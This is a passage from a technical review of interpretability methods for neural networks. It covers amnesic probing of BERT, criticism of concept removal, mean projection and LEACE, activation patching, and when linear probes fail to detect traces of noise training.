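| Part of speech, fine | 13.2 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
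| Part of speech, coarse | 31.8 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 86.1 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Without any removal, BERT predicted words with about 94% accuracy, helped by seeing the word in its input. A probe could easily find the start and end of phrases, but removing that information did not harm word prediction. Elazar and colleagues also found no correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removal, though six properties are too few to settle the question.

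The conclusion that the information is not used applies here only to the last layer. When the researchers hid the word from BERT and removed information about phrase boundaries from the middle layers, word prediction got worse. The result for grammatical relations is also doubtful, because the method removed 738 directions from 768-dimensional activations, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage.

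#### The objection to removal

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argued that the method can indicate that a model uses a property when it does not. This can happen when the property, which they call the concept, is correlated with the task. Suppose a representation has one feature for the concept and one for the task. In most examples, both features are 1 or both are −1. In a few, the concept feature is 3 and the task feature is −1, or the concept feature is −3 and the task feature is 1. The concept feature alone always identifies the concept.

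A common kind of probe places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. That distance is 1 if the probe uses only the concept feature and 1.41 if it weights both features equally, so it uses both, although this doesn't improve its accuracy. Removing the probe's direction then turns both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) into (0, 0). A classifier that relied entirely on the task feature would then perform at chance on these examples, and an observer would wrongly conclude that it had been using the concept.

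Kumar and colleagues confirmed this with classifiers trained on data with a single value of the concept, so the classifiers could not have learned to use it. One classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negative words such as "nobody". Repeated removal reduced this classifier to guessing whenever the concept and the correct answers were correlated in the data used for removal. Removing random directions is a weak safeguard against this error, since they are unlikely to overlap as much with the task feature.

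#### More precise removal

Later methods remove fewer directions. For each label, mean projection removes one direction, from the average of all other examples to the average of the examples with that label. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a method that removes all linearly decodable information about a property while changing the activations as little as possible.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran three of the BERT experiments with both methods. The table gives the accuracy of word prediction in percent after removing the property, and after removing equally many random directions:

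| Property | Original method | Random | Mean projection | Random | LEACE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 94.0 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Part of speech, fine | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 93.9 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

With the original method, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so those results were no evidence that BERT uses those properties. With the newer methods, targeted removal always did more damage, which is stronger evidence of use. However, the estimated effect is now much smaller, with a loss for grammatical relations of 7 to 15 points instead of 85.

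This does not fully answer Kumar and colleagues' objection. In the example with two features, the averages of the two groups also differ in the task feature, so mean projection would remove part of it. LEACE must also remove part of it, because the task feature carries linear information about the property. As long as the property and the task are correlated, a drop in performance can come from losing the property or from losing part of the task feature.

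### Transplanting activations

Activation patching, another way to test whether a network uses the information a probe decodes, replaces part of the network's activations with those from a different input. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) applies it to a vision transformer that counts black shapes. The network processes each tile of the image separately at first. An extra position, the CLS token, collects information from all the tiles, and the network uses this token to give its answer.

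In the final layers, a linear probe on a tile that contained a shape could predict the total count with over 90% accuracy, but replacing that tile's activations didn't change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly on such tiles, yet moving a tile's activations from an image with two shapes into an image with one changed the answer from one to two. A probe could also decode the count from the CLS token by the middle layers, but replacing that token's activations changed the answer only in the final layers.

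The network's architecture partly explains the result for tiles in the final layers. Tiles can affect the answer only through the CLS token, and after the last layer they can no longer affect it. The result still illustrates how information can remain in a representation after the network has stopped using it. The experiment used a single trained network and simple artificial images, so it does not show how common this mismatch is.

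Larger models show similar gaps. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) fitted linear maps that recover the broader category a term belongs to. The maps worked in all four models tested, but in one, Qwen3 14B, changing the activations along the same directions had little influence on the words it predicted. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe that separates true from false statements. They split the model's activations into many simpler features and disabled different groups of them. The features most closely aligned with the probe's direction did not necessarily drive the model's answers, so the probe's coefficients alone could not identify the features that did.

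To test whether the trace of training noise affects a network's behaviour, one could run a clean photograph through a plain network, replace its layer 2 activations with the aligned ones from a noise-trained network, and run the remaining layers. This requires restoring the original scale and average and using all the units, not just the 1,000 principal components that He and colleagues kept. If the output changed in the way that training with noise changes it, the trace would affect behaviour. This would still not show that the network uses information about its training. For example, training with noise may have weakened the response to fine texture, so that later layers receive a weaker signal.

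### When a probe fails

When a linear probe does no better than chance, the model may still be using the information, because the network's later layers are not linear. Elazar and colleagues write that the model cannot be using information that a probe fails to decode, which is too strong for linear probes. Baker and colleagues point out that the information may be present in another format.

A linear probe can miss a strong trace. Suppose an activation is 0 in networks trained without noise, while in networks trained with noise it is 1 for half the seeds and -1 for the other half. The average is 0 in both cases, so a linear regression cannot distinguish the two groups, but the square of the activation identifies the noise-trained networks perfectly. Nonlinear traces occur in practice. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* cites work in which a nonlinear probe recovered sentence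 structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

Trying a nonlinear probe on whole networks takes little extra work. In the version of ridge regression that uses a table $K$ of similarities between networks, one replaces each inner product with

$$K_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x_i - x_j\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the aligned vectors of two networks and $\ell$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The rest of the procedure stays the same, with $\ell$ as one more number to choose in the inner loop of the cross-validation. With only a few dozen networks, such a probe may also fail for lack of data.

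Alignment or the reduction to 1,000 components may also have discarded the trace, or it may lie in another layer. When BERT predicted a hidden word, the word's coarse part of speech mattered most around layer 3 and in layer 12, but probes could extract it accurately only towards the last layers.

A failure is more informative if the researcher knows which traces the probe could have detected. To find out, the researcher can add an artificial trace to the real data by shifting each network's aligned vector along a fixed direction, in proportion to that network's noise level. The shift is then reduced until the probe no longer detects it. If the probe detects a shift of 2% of the vector's length per step of noise but not one of 1%, a failure on the unaltered data is evidence against linear traces of 2% or more in that direction. The test should cover several directions, including some in which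 the networks hardly vary, because ridge regression is least sensitive there.
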